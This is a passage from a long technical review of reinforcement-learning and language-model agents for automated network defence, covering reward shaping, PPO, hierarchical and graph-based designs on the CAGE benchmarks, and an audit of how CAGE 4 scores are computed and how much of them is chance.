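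Extra reward signals can help if they are small and well chosen. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) kept the standard reward but asked a language model during training how to treat newly compromised hosts. The agent received up to 0.01 extra points when its action matched the advice. On CAGE 2 against B-line, it scored −17.9 after 300,000 steps, compared with −21.5 for ordinary PPO. The trained agent no longer needs the language model, so it can respond quickly.

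They also tried *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Φ rates how good a situation is, so the agent gains points for moving to a better one and loses them for moving back. In standard theory this leaves the best policy unchanged, but here the agent finished at −24.7, worse than with no shaping. All of these results are measured with the standard CAGE reward, so they show that advice can speed up learning but not whether the standard reward values are right.

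### Changing priorities during an incident

Even well-chosen reward weights can become wrong during an attack. The freight company may care most about keeping the dispatch server running until it learns that the attacker is copying customer records. The company cannot retrain its agent while the theft continues.

One solution is to train several agents in advance. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues enlarged the CAGE 2 network and added a second objective, the number of services that a simulated user could reach on a random machine. Restoring a machine closed any extra services the defender had started there. The team trained 11 policies, each with different weights on security and user access.

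The most security-focused policy scored −687 for security and 2,360 for access. An intermediate policy roughly doubled the access score to 4,817, while security fell to −1,159. The access-only policy reached 5,498 for access, but its security score fell to −4,577. When the team switched policies halfway through an episode, the agent's behaviour changed. But each policy took about four hours to train, and adding objectives would require many more policies. A single neural network meant to follow any requested balance produced similar results regardless of the balance requested.

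Mujtaba and colleagues instead adjust one trained agent while it is running, a method they call *policy shaping*. They use the three traditional aims of information security: confidentiality (keeping data from people who should not see it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping services usable). Their modified CAGE 2 network has an authentication server, a database server and a web server. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and web servers, and availability on all three. They left these servers out of the training reward, so without policy shaping the agent had no incentive to protect them.

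The method mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a ∣ o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a ∣ o) + α π_align(a ∣ o)

Here a is an action and o is what the agent observes. π_RL is the trained policy, π_align favours actions that serve the chosen aim, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the mixture of the two. To build π_align, the method scores each action for its effect on the aim and measures the distance d between that score and the ideal score. It gives each action a weight of e^(−d), then scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

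Suppose the agent can either restore the database server or place a decoy on the operational server. The trained policy gives these actions probabilities of 10% and 90%. The operator chooses confidentiality, for which restoring the server has the ideal score of 1 and placing the decoy scores 0. Their distances from the ideal are 0 and 1, which give them weights of 1 and 0.37. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights become 73% and 27%.

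| α | Restore the database server | Place the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 58% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |

The scale of the scores matters when there is a realistic number of actions. The smallest network tested has 178. If one action were ideal and the other 177 were at distance 1, the ideal action would have a probability of only 1.5%. If the others were at distance 10, it would have a probability of 99%.

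The adaptive version sets α automatically. While no server relevant to the aim is affected by an attack, α is 0 and the agent follows its trained policy. When the agent observes such an effect, α becomes 1. In the example, the chance of restoring the database server would rise from 10% to 73%. The switch comes at least one step late, because the agent waits for visible damage rather than early warning signs.

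### The price of switching

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on networks of 16 to 61 hosts and averaged the results of five trained agents in each setting. The attacker chose its targets from the three kinds of server. In the table, the first number in each cell is the standard reward per episode. The second is a damage score that weights confidentiality at 0.6 and the other two aims at 0.2 each. Larger networks had longer episodes, so rewards are comparable only within a row.

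| Hosts | Ordinary agent | Adaptive, confidentiality | Adaptive, availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −588; 0.61 | −970; 0.28 | −1,842; 0.08 |
| 31 | −1,054; 0.60 | −1,975; 0.30 | −5,353; 0.08 |
| 46 | −2,102; 0.59 | −3,264; 0.31 | −11,206; 0.08 |
| 61 | −2,358; 0.61 | −4,332; 0.32 | −17,074; 0.08 |

Protecting confidentiality roughly halved the damage at every network size, and the agent lost less than twice as many points as the ordinary agent. Protecting availability reduced the damage further, but the agent lost about seven times as many points as the ordinary agent on 61 hosts, compared with three times as many on 16 hosts. Availability covers every critical server, so an attack on any of them draws the agent away from the rest of the network. Prioritising integrity hardly reduced the overall damage, partly because the damage score gives integrity little weight.

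Leaving α at 1 throughout was worse. On 16 hosts with confidentiality as the aim, the reward fell to −3,648, below the −3,199 of an agent that only watched the network. The adaptive rule avoided most of that loss. When the attacker ignored the three servers, the rule barely lowered the reward, which was −731 on 16 hosts compared with −729 for the ordinary agent. Against an unfamiliar attacker that went straight for confidential data, the rule cut damage from 0.83 to 0.17 but slightly reduced the reward.

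Retraining with a bonus for the chosen aim did better than policy shaping on the smallest network. When the aim was availability, it left damage of only 0.01, with a reward of −1,146. On the network with 61 hosts, it left damage of 0.61, no better than the ordinary agent. Policy shaping therefore has its clearest advantage on large networks and when priorities change too quickly for retraining. But an attacker who learned the adaptive rule could damage a web server to draw the agent away from a more valuable target. The tests did not include such an attacker.

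### Who sets the prices

Neither Bates and colleagues nor Mujtaba and colleagues settles who should choose the priorities. A clean-network bonus avoids a long list of penalties, but someone still has to decide whether an interrupted factory is worse than several compromised laptops. Policy shaping lets an operator choose an aim during an incident, but someone has to decide which servers that aim covers and how much of the ordinary defence to give up. The weights in the damage score come from earlier research rather than from an organisation that would suffer the damage.

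Language models can propose reward values, but people still have to choose among them. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a reward function based on expert advice, which deducted 20 points for placing a decoy. They asked the model to make the defender more "proactive". One resulting version awarded 20 points for each decoy, plus 2 more at every later step, so an agent could collect points with no attacker present. Another version deducted 5 points per decoy. An operator who asks for a more proactive agent needs to see such numbers before training starts.

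It is also unclear how well simulated loss of service matches real loss. MiniCAGE counts restores, and O'Driscoll and colleagues count reachable services, but neither measures whether people can finish their work. Mujtaba and colleagues' damage score counts only successful attacks. An agent could repeatedly restore the authentication server, keeping it offline so that nobody could log in, and still score well on availability.

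The freight company would face the same problem if it copied the CAGE 2 penalties. Suppose restoring the dispatch server takes an hour, and each simulated step represents a minute. The agent would lose 600 points if an attacker stopped the server for that hour, but only 1 point for restoring it, even though the lorries would stay in the yard either way. The managers could instead penalise the agent for each minute without dispatch, whoever caused the outage, and set a higher penalty before the morning departures than at midnight. To set those penalties, they would need records of how many deliveries past outages had delayed.

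## Training the defender

Once the simulator and reward are in place, an algorithm has to find a policy that earns a high return. In cyber defence this is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), on its own or inside a larger design. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Most later designs for network defence keep PPO and change other parts of the design, such as what the agent observes, how it divides its decisions or which opponents it trains against.

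### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO usually trains two neural networks together. The *actor* is the policy, which turns an observation into a probability for each action. The *critic* predicts the return the agent will earn from that point on. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current actor defends several copies of the simulated network for a fixed number of steps.
2. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the result was than the critic predicted.
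3. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage slightly more likely and those with a negative advantage slightly less likely. It also corrects the critic's predictions.
4. After several passes over the same data, it discards the data and collects more with the new actor.

The simplest estimate of the advantage looks one step ahead:

A = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and V the critic's prediction. In the single-server example, suppose the critic predicts a return of −1.2 after a first alert. The agent restores the server and receives a reward of −1, and the critic predicts a return of 0.19 for the two quiet steps that follow. The advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 0.19 + 1.2, or about +0.37, so training should make restoring more likely.

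How much more likely depends on PPO's central formula, which the algorithm tries to make as large as possible:

L = average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The ratio ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and a common value of ε is 0.2. If the old actor restored the server 20% of the time in this situation, raising that to 24% makes ρ equal to 1.2. When the advantage is positive, raising the probability further adds nothing to the objective for this example. When the advantage is negative, the gain stops once ρ falls to 0.8. Taking the minimum lets the penalty keep growing when an update goes the wrong way, for example by making a bad action more likely, so later updates can still reverse the change.

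This caution is needed because the advantages were estimated from situations the old policy reached, and a very different policy will reach others. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the formula on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, because the trained policy did far worse than the random one on one task.

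A defender's neural networks can be small. Mujtaba and colleagues gave the actor and critic two hidden layers of 256 units each and trained them for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps. An actor of that size has about 117,000 parameters on the standard CAGE 2 network, which has 52 inputs and 145 actions. *Beyond CAGE*, by a team at Apple, timed a single PPO defender at 0.27 milliseconds per decision.

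### Specialists and a controller

A single policy has to compromise between attackers that call for different defences. Several CAGE 2 entrants instead used a specialist for each attacker and a controller to pick between them, as the winner of the first CAGE challenge had done. That earlier winner's controller was itself a PPO policy, as *Beyond CAGE* describes. A team from Cardiff University won CAGE 2 with a hand-written rule as the controller. The team's total score over two attackers and three episode lengths was −54.57, compared with −95.47 for the organisers' PPO agent and −823.89 for a simple rule that restores hosts.

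*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* concluded that such hierarchical designs were the strongest of the four kinds entered. Dividing the decision does not always help, however. An entry from the Apple team that used one policy to choose the type of action and another to choose the host came fourteenth with −120.15, worse than the organisers' undivided agent. The team's best entry, which came second with −57.14, chose actions by a vote among 37 PPO policies. The team also trained a defender with an error-free detector and prior knowledge of which attacker it faced. That defender scored −54.73, no better than Cardiff's, so the leading entries had little room to improve in this competition.

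### H-MARL: five agents with a shared reward

In CAGE 4 every blue agent receives the same reward, so an agent can lose points for an intrusion in a section of the network it cannot see. Each agent also has between 92 and 242 actions to choose from. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems with H-MARL, which they describe in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*. Each agent has its own critic, which observes only that agent's section. A master policy decides whether to investigate or recover, and a sub-policy trained for that job picks the action and the host.

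The agents also needed a memory, because CAGE 4 reports each alert only once. Keeping unresolved alerts in the observation improved the reward of an ordinary PPO team by 12%. Adding the malicious files found by analysing hosts improved the reward by another 42%, and adding attackers' contacts with decoys improved it by another 11%. All the teams below had these additions.

| Team | Reward | Recoveries of infected hosts | Recoveries of clean hosts |
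|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL, fixed rule as master | −129.5 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| H-MARL, learned master | −181.6 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary PPO | −180.0 | 10.5 | 28.0 |
| Master and sub-policies learned together | −255.6 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

The master in the best team followed a hand-written rule to recover if there was a sign of compromise and otherwise investigate. The learned master earned no more reward than ordinary PPO, but it interrupted far fewer clean hosts. People using those hosts would notice the difference, though the reward barely reflects it. The learned master also learned three to five times faster, given sub-policies that were already trained.

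Singh and colleagues argue that a learned master policy is useful when nobody can write a good rule for choosing between sub-policies. They added a third sub-policy for blocking traffic and tested a rule that, when there was no sign of compromise, chose randomly between investigating (75%) and controlling traffic (25%). Training under that rule was unstable, while the learned master did well. This is weak evidence against rules in general, since few security teams would block traffic at random.

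### When the network or the attacker changes

The CAGE 2 entrants trained and competed on the same network layout. *Beyond CAGE* tested the agents on slightly changed layouts without retraining them. One test swapped the identities of four office machines, another swapped two servers, and a third gave the attacker extra routes from the office machines to the servers.

| Defender | Original | Office machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
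|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 policies voting | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One PPO policy | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

The agents failed because each input bit belongs to a particular host, so they had learned facts about individual machines. After the server swap, for example, they placed decoys that did not suit the operating system. The extra routes did the least damage. The Apple team considers them the most realistic test, because an organisation usually knows what its machines run but may not know every path between them.

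The voting policies defended less well against an unfamiliar attacker, even though it was less efficient. The team altered Meander so that it sometimes wasted turns attacking hosts it already held. In 100-step episodes, the simple restoring rule's score improved from −192.6 to −175.2, while the voting policies' score fell from −19.5 to −26.8. The voting policies still defended far better than the rule, but their advantage shrank.

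A controller can fail more abruptly. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) made the scripted attackers do nothing on about half of their turns. Cardiff's score worsened by as much as 1,982%. Its controller picked the specialist for B-line when it faced the slower Meander. This kind of failure matters more to the freight company than a few points of score on the original network, because the company replaces laptops and cannot choose its attackers.

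### Graph networks

King and colleagues handle changes in network layout with a *graph neural network*, which represents hosts as nodes and their connections as links. Each layer combines a host's description with those of its neighbours, using the same learned numbers for every host. After two layers, the description includes information from every host within two links. A small shared neural network then scores each action on each host. A new laptop adds a node and a few scores but no new numbers to train, and the order in which the program lists the hosts doesn't matter. One version also adds a summary of the whole network to each host's description, so that the agent can compare a local problem with a more urgent one elsewhere.

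They trained this version on one random Yawning Titan network of 40 machines and tested it on 50 others of the same size. It scored 0.996, where 1 means the attacker never took a host. Two earlier designs scored about 0.2. But when they repeated the test with 20-machine networks, it scored only 0.56, so training on a single network is not always enough.

On CAGE 2, shuffling every host changed the flexible agent's score by less than 2%. A related agent that read the hosts in a fixed order fell to −1,951, about as bad as acting at random. On the original network, the flexible agent scored −60.1, slightly behind Cardiff's −54.6, which seems a small loss for an agent that can cope with change. Adding or removing one host usually had little effect, but adding eight office machines to the original 13 hosts made the network hard for it to defend.

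KEEP, an agent of this design, came fifth in CAGE 4, where the network layout changes in every episode. The four entries above it all relied on hand-written rules. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* reproduced the published scores of KEEP and H-MARL but found large differences between retrained copies of KEEP.

Dudman and Bull instead use a graph network to compress a network section of any size into 70 numbers, from which PPO chooses one of the five general instructions described earlier. Because the agent's inputs and outputs stay the same size, the researchers could train one agent on all five sections and deploy copies of it. This shared agent scored −2,048 in CAGE 4, compared with −2,773 for five separately trained agents and −2,825 for ordinary PPO. Both graph-based versions acted in 6–7% of steps, while ordinary PPO acted in about a third. The sections differed in size but came from the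 same simulator, so the result does not show that the agent would work on an unrelated network. Researchers in Sweden have taken a related design to a cyber range.

### Searching ahead

An ordinary PPO actor chooses an action from its observation without looking ahead. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which is used in chess and Go programs, tries out sequences of actions in a model and concentrates on the promising ones. Hammar and colleagues applied it to CAGE 2 in 2024. Their defender keeps searching during defense, so it can adapt to a new network layout, but people first have to describe which parts of the network affect which others.

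Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ACDZero*, search only during training. Their agent learns its own model of how the network responds, then runs 16 imagined sequences before each real action. At each point in a sequence, it tries the action with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + cP(s, a)√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return the search has found for action a in situation s. P is the actor's probability for that action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the number of times the search has tried any action in s. The constant c sets the balance between Q and a bonus for actions to which the actor gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The bonus for an action shrinks each time the search tries it. Training then raises the actor's probabilities for the actions the search tried most. Once trained, the actor runs without the search,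 at its usual speed.

ACDZero scored −150.0 in CAGE 4, compared with KEEP's −193.7. It lost 22.5% fewer points, which the paper calls a 29.2% improvement. It kept 82% of hosts clean instead of 74%, and the attacker interrupted the critical service 1.3 times per episode instead of 2.5. It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the search, because the score given for ACDZero without search is −193.68, identical to KEEP's competition score, which suggests that it is the published figure and not a new run. Training also took nearly twice the computation, with 2.5 times as much per step and three-quarters as many episodes.

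Designs are even harder to compare across papers, because the same algorithm can score very differently. With 500-step episodes in CAGE 4, ordinary PPO scored −2,825 in Dudman and Bull's tests, −597 in Li and colleagues' and −180 in Singh and colleagues'. Singh's team had added memory and better evidence to the observations, trained on far more data and prevented agents from choosing new actions while busy. Such changes can evidently matter more than whether a design uses a graph, a hierarchy or a search.

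### Behaviour trees and new forms of attack

A *behaviour tree* is a branching plan of checks and actions, in which each part signals whether it is running, has succeeded or has failed. Defenders from 2024 and 2025 used such trees to switch between learned policies when the attacker's behaviour changed. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) instead uses one to train attackers. The tree rewards the attacker for each stage of a plan, such as reaching the servers and then the operational server, so the attacker does not have to discover the whole attack before receiving any reward.

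Researchers gave the CAGE 2 attacker two new abilities: flooding a host with traffic, and a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They trained attackers against a fixed KEEP defender, then retrained KEEP against those attackers and the two scripted ones. The table shows how much of each episode the attacker spent interrupting the operational server.

| New abilities | Before retraining | After retraining | Defender's reward, before and after |
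|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | −42.1; −35.9 |
| Flooding | 43% | 0% | −392.4; −21.3 |
| Stealthy exploit | 71% | 8% | −757.5; −55.2 |
| Both | 63% | 0% | −894.1; −39.7 |

KEEP's ability to handle a changed layout therefore did not prepare it for new attacks. Cardiff's defender was weaker still. Neither scripted attacker ever interrupted the server, but a trained attacker with no new abilities did so in 66% of steps. After retraining, KEEP scored only a few points lower against the scripted attackers. But Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the attackers it had practised on. They did not train another attacker to look for weaknesses in the new policy, as a determined opponent would.

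### Language models as defenders

A language model needs no training in the simulator, and its pretraining text already includes some information about many networks and attacks. *COHORT* (2026) describes language-model agents as an answer to two weaknesses of RL policies: they are opaque and hard to move to another environment. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested such agents on CAGE 4 by turning each agent's observation into text and asking a model for an action and a reason. The table compares their results with those of the PPO agent that Martinez and colleagues trained with a language model's advice.

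| | KEEP team | GPT-4o mini team | PPO with advice in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −493 in CAGE 4 | −2,547 in CAGE 4 | Somewhat better than ordinary PPO in CAGE 2 |
| Running time | 45 seconds | 4,705 seconds | That of an ordinary PPO agent |
| Main cost | Training before use | 2,500 model calls per episode | Training, including the advice |
| Explanations | None | A reason for every action | None once training ends |

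The large difference in score is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in early 2025, and language models have improved greatly since. Each test also lasted only two episodes, and the set-up put the language-model agents at a disadvantage. The prompt didn't mention the reward, and each request contained only the current observation and the last action. The prompt also warned that restoring a host disrupts users, which may be why the agents avoided doing so. The difference in speed matters more for testing than for live defence. The slower team took roughly a second per decision, while the fastest attack mentioned earlier took 27 seconds, but thousands of test episodes would take months and incur a charge for every decision.

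The explanations were useful but not reliable. Castro and colleagues sorted 499 reasons given by o3-mini, a stronger model that defended one section alongside four KEEP agents. About 39% concerned decoys that had failed or were still being set up, which suggests the model had trouble with multi-step actions. In other cases it attributed a warning to the wrong agent or changed the meaning of an action. An operator could spot such mistakes by reading the reasons, which KEEP agents don't provide, but a reason based on a misread alert can still sound sensible.

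The tests did not support the hope that language models adapt more easily. GPT-4o mini's scores varied about five times as much between attackers as KEEP's did. The GPT-4o mini team did worse than no defence against an attacker that concentrated on the critical service. Castro and colleagues partly blame the scoring, which measures lost service better than it measures an attacker's control of the network.

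More recent designs are meant to limit these errors. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) adapts lookahead from RL by having a language model predict the consequences of possible responses before choosing one. Martinez and colleagues restrict the language model's advice in CAGE 2 to analysing, removing and restoring. Ordinary code checks each reply, and advice expires, which limits how long a mistake can affect the PPO agent.

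Discarding the language model after training means losing its explanations and its ability to follow new instructions. Keeping it as a planner could preserve both. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that only plan with models that also choose individual actions, on Cyberwheel networks of different sizes, and notes that no earlier work had compared the two systematically. If planning alone works well enough, a language model could revise the plan every few minutes and explain it to the operator, while a PPO policy responds to alerts in milliseconds.

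## Checking what a benchmark score shows

Researchers rank most of these designs by their average reward over many episodes of CAGE 2 or CAGE 4. In November 2026 James Rice, Ji Hwan Park and Andres Kwasinski of the Rochester Institute of Technology published *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of the newer benchmark. They found that two scores can differ by more than 100 points even when the agents defended the network in exactly the same way.

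### The CAGE 4 benchmark

A single learning agent scales poorly to a large company network. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents CAGE 4 as a test of whether a team of agents can do better. According to the challenge description, *cage challenge 4*, the network belongs to a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Five blue agents defend the headquarters and two deployed networks. A fourth network, owned by a contractor, has no defender, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there. Attackers can also get in when a simulated user opens a phishing email or uses a compromised service. Every episode has a new layout, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each section.

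The score starts at 0 and can only fall. *2 Agents*, a CAGE Challenge tutorial for entrants, explains that most of the reward depends on what happens to the simulated users. The blue team loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker interrupts a service. The penalties change as the base moves from planning to mission A and then to mission B.

| Event | Planning | Mission A | Mission B |
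|---|---|---|---|
| A headquarters user cannot work | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A user in mission A's operational section cannot work | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| The attacker interrupts a service in that section | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| A contractor cannot reach a service | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The organisers ran each entry for 100 episodes of 500 steps against one scripted attacker, which chooses its actions at random with fixed probabilities. They ranked the entries by mean reward alone.

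The winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46, while a team that does nothing scores about −6,593. Two versions of PUNCH Cyber's hand-written rule came third and fourth. The company's *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* describes the rule, which analyses the machines in each section in turn and restores any that contain malicious files. One version scored −142.72, and the other, which received the results of each analysis differently, scored −167.25. The company's PPO agent scored −1,113.1.

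KEEP, the graph-based agent that came fifth with −193.68, has become a standard baseline because its developers released it. Rice and colleagues write that none of the four entries above it released code, but PUNCH Cyber has published both versions of its rule. Researchers can therefore compare a new agent with PUNCH Cyber's rule, which is a stronger baseline than KEEP and simple enough to read.

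### Orders that the simulator discards

Rice and colleagues tested the released copies of KEEP and H-MARL, the hierarchical team. For H-MARL, they used the version whose master is a fixed rule. They ran both defenders on the same 100 random layouts and recorded what the simulator did at every step. The audit covers only one benchmark and two defenders. Its main finding cannot apply to CAGE 2, because every action there takes one step, and nobody has checked whether Cyberwheel has the same fault.

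A restore takes five steps, and agents are supposed to wait until it finishes, but the simulator accepts an order at every step. If the agent is busy, the simulator discards the order without an error and logs only that the agent slept. If the discarded order was a restore, the team still loses one point.

If an agent starts to restore a server and orders another restore at each of the next four steps, the simulator carries out one restore but deducts five points. Rice and colleagues confirmed this by sending four such orders to a busy agent, and the team lost four extra points.

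A comment in the simulator's code describes the deduction as a flat penalty for the host's downtime. Penalizing downtime is reasonable, but a discarded order causes none. The team also loses points whenever users cannot work because their machine is being rebuilt, so some downtime counts twice.

An agent can avoid the extra penalties if its input shows when it is busy, but the standard observation leaves this out. KEEP and H-MARL each add software that checks whether the agent is busy. The table shows the average score per episode with that check on and off.

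| Defender | Check on | Check off | Points lost | Restores ordered while busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

H-MARL took the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes, whether the check was on or off. The team defended the network equally well in both settings but lost more than twice as many points in one as in the other. Extra penalties account for the whole difference, as they do for KEEP.

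Even with the check on, the restore penalty makes up 41% of KEEP's loss and 27% of H-MARL's, and it accounts for 40 of the 51 points between them. H-MARL's lead is still meaningful because needless restores are a fault in a defender, but most of the gap does not reflect greater damage by attackers to KEEP's network.

Agents built on language models can send many orders that never run. Castro and colleagues left sleeping out of o3-mini's list of actions to keep it active. In 101 of its 499 reasons, the model wrote that a decoy was still being set up but ordered an analysis anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards any such order to a busy agent. Analyses carry no penalty, so these orders did not lower the score, but counting the agent's orders would overstate how much it did.

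The simulator's maintainers have known since April 2024 that it discards these orders, and they consider this intended. When a user reported a different inconsistency in the restore penalty, the maintainers replied that they would probably leave the code alone, because changing it would make new agents impossible to compare with old ones. Leaving it alone also means that agents are still penalized for actions that never happened.

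### Holding a supervisor's orders

Rice and colleagues built their recording tool to study what a human supervisor adds to a trained defender. So far they have tested only a scripted rule in the supervisor's place. The rule reads the simulator's true state, which no operator could see, and orders a restore wherever it finds the attacker. It waits at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent.

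For the first month, the rule sent its orders whether or not the agent was busy. The researchers then changed the software so that it consulted the rule only when the agent was free. They tested both methods against the standard attacker and a more damaging one they designed.

| Defender and attacker | No supervisor | Orders sent at any time | Orders held until the agent is free |
|---|---|---|---|
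| KEEP, standard | −187.3 | −200.2 | −174.8 |
| H-MARL, standard | −136.4 | −160.7 | −133.1 |
| KEEP, more damaging | −1,115.7 | −663.4 | −490.7 |
| H-MARL, more damaging | −842.8 | −744.2 | −428.0 |

The supervisor at first seemed to make both defenders worse against the standard attacker. Holding the orders removed that loss, but the remaining gains are too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

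Against the more damaging attacker, holding the orders changed the researchers' conclusion that a hierarchical team was harder to direct. They had based it on tests with orders sent at any time, where the rule recovered 49% of the extra damage for KEEP but only 14% for H-MARL. In those tests, only 36% of the orders to H-MARL ran, compared with 61% of those to KEEP, mostly because H-MARL's agents were busy more often. With held orders, the rule recovered 67% for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL.

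Holding orders also changed which timing scored better. A version of the rule that sent restores as fast as it found targets originally scored −874, worse than the −680 of a version that spaced them out. With held orders, the fast version scored −328 and the spaced version −490.

These figures somewhat overstate the harm from the discarded orders themselves, because the rule waited its full 32 steps even after an order that never ran, whereas a supervisor who noticed the failure could try again sooner. The figures also don't measure how well a person would choose the orders, since the rule always had the attacker's location.

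### How much of a score is chance

KEEP's policy gives each action a probability and picks one at random, so the same policy can defend the same network differently each time. The official evaluation script can fix the random numbers that generate the network, but not those the policy uses. Rice and colleagues therefore evaluated KEEP four times on the same 100 layouts. It scored −187.32, −196.09, −198.44 and −183.51.

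The best and worst of these scores are 14.9 points apart, although they belong to an identical policy. Their mean is −191.34 and their standard deviation is 7.08, so the standard error of the mean is 7.08 ÷ √4 = 3.54. With only four scores, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side:

−191.34 ± 3.18 × 3.54 = −202.6 to −180.1

The published score of −193.68 lies inside that interval, so the audit reproduced it. But the top two leaderboard entries are only 4.65 points apart, less than a third of the difference between two evaluations of the same KEEP policy. If the leading entries vary as much as KEEP does, each would need about 1,400 episodes to distinguish a gap of that size from chance, and the competition ran 100. H-MARL's 51-point lead over KEEP is far too large to be noise of this kind.

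To interpret a score, readers also need to know how the agent picks its actions. When KEEP always took its most probable action, it scored −552.22 on the same layouts, almost three times its usual loss.

Evaluating one trained agent repeatedly measures that agent, not the method that produced it. Hicks and colleagues say that a valid comparison needs several independent training runs, each with a different seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices). They find that security papers often omit these repeated runs. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP with three seeds after repairing faults in its training program, and the copies scored −316.7, −218.7 and −190.0. Two copies were still changing when training stopped, so some of the 127-point spread may reflect how fast each copy learned.

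ACDZero's 44-point lead over KEEP is too large to be evaluation noise but much smaller than this spread. ACDZero outscored all three copies, which suggests that it is a good agent, but researchers would need to train several copies of it to show how much its method contributed.

The length of training can also affect a comparison. In another experiment, Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without its busy check, using four seeds. After 100 updates, the version without the check was ahead for every seed. From 200 updates onwards, it was behind for every seed, so a researcher who stopped at 100 would have recommended the wrong version.

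### Facing a more damaging attacker

The scores so far mostly come from tests against the attacker that the organisers supplied. Rice and colleagues gave their own attacker the same actions but changed how often it chose each one. Their attacker takes full control of hosts sooner and then spends more of its time disrupting services. It also tends to return to hosts it already controls, where it can immediately cause damage again.

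Against this attacker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL's from −136.43 to −842.76, so both lost about six times as many points as before. H-MARL's new score overstates its typical performance because it was the best of six evaluations, which averaged −883. H-MARL still ranked ahead of KEEP.

Intermediate versions of the attacker show which change did the most harm. The percentage in the table is the share of the attacker's next-host choices reserved for hosts it fully controls.

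| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187.3 |
| Faster, with no preference for hosts it controls | −316.6 |
| Faster, 16% | −539.2 |
| Faster, 32% | −773.1 |
| Faster, 64% | −1,115.7 |

Speed alone explains only about a seventh of the fall in the score. The rest appeared as the attacker returned more often to hosts it held, which makes each host that KEEP fails to clean lower the score by more. Part of the fall therefore reflects more damage per compromised host, rather than more compromised hosts.

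A simple rule given the exact list of compromised hosts scored −274.9 against this attacker. No real defender has that information, but the result shows that most of KEEP's loss was avoidable in principle.

The attacker was also designed to cause losses, and real intruders may behave differently. Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against eight attackers from another research project, and it scored between −98.5 and −205.7. Seven of the eight did less damage than the standard attacker. An agent's CAGE 4 score can therefore be better or worse than its score against a different attacker. The organisers tested the best agents of the top four teams against stealthier and more aggressive attackers, but the leaderboard gives only the standard result.

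### What counts as a correct recovery

Some papers report *recovery precision* alongside the reward. This is the share of an agent's recoveries that were performed on hosts the attacker had compromised. It should show whether an agent restores healthy machines, but the figure depends heavily on how researchers count.

KEEP carried out about 77 restores per episode. Rice and colleagues first counted a restore as correct if the attacker was on the host just before the restore finished, and 45.6% (about 35) were correct. When they then counted a restore as correct if the agent had received an alert about the host since last cleaning it, 71.6% of the same restores (about 55) were correct.

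The alert-based measure can reward slow defenders. An alert stays on the list until the agent cleans the host, even if an ordinary user triggered it, so an agent that cleans few hosts has more targets that count as correct. In the audit's supervised runs against the standard attacker, such a list covered 38% of the defended hosts at a typical moment, but the attacker was present on only 28.5% of the listed hosts.

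The timing of the check also matters. At first, the researchers checked each host after the restore had finished. The attacker was gone by then, so almost every successful restore counted as a mistake, and KEEP's precision was below 1%.

The ACDZero paper reports a precision of 71% for ACDZero and 61% for KEEP, but it does not define a correct recovery. Its figure for KEEP falls between the audit's two figures, so readers cannot tell what the ten-point difference between the agents means.

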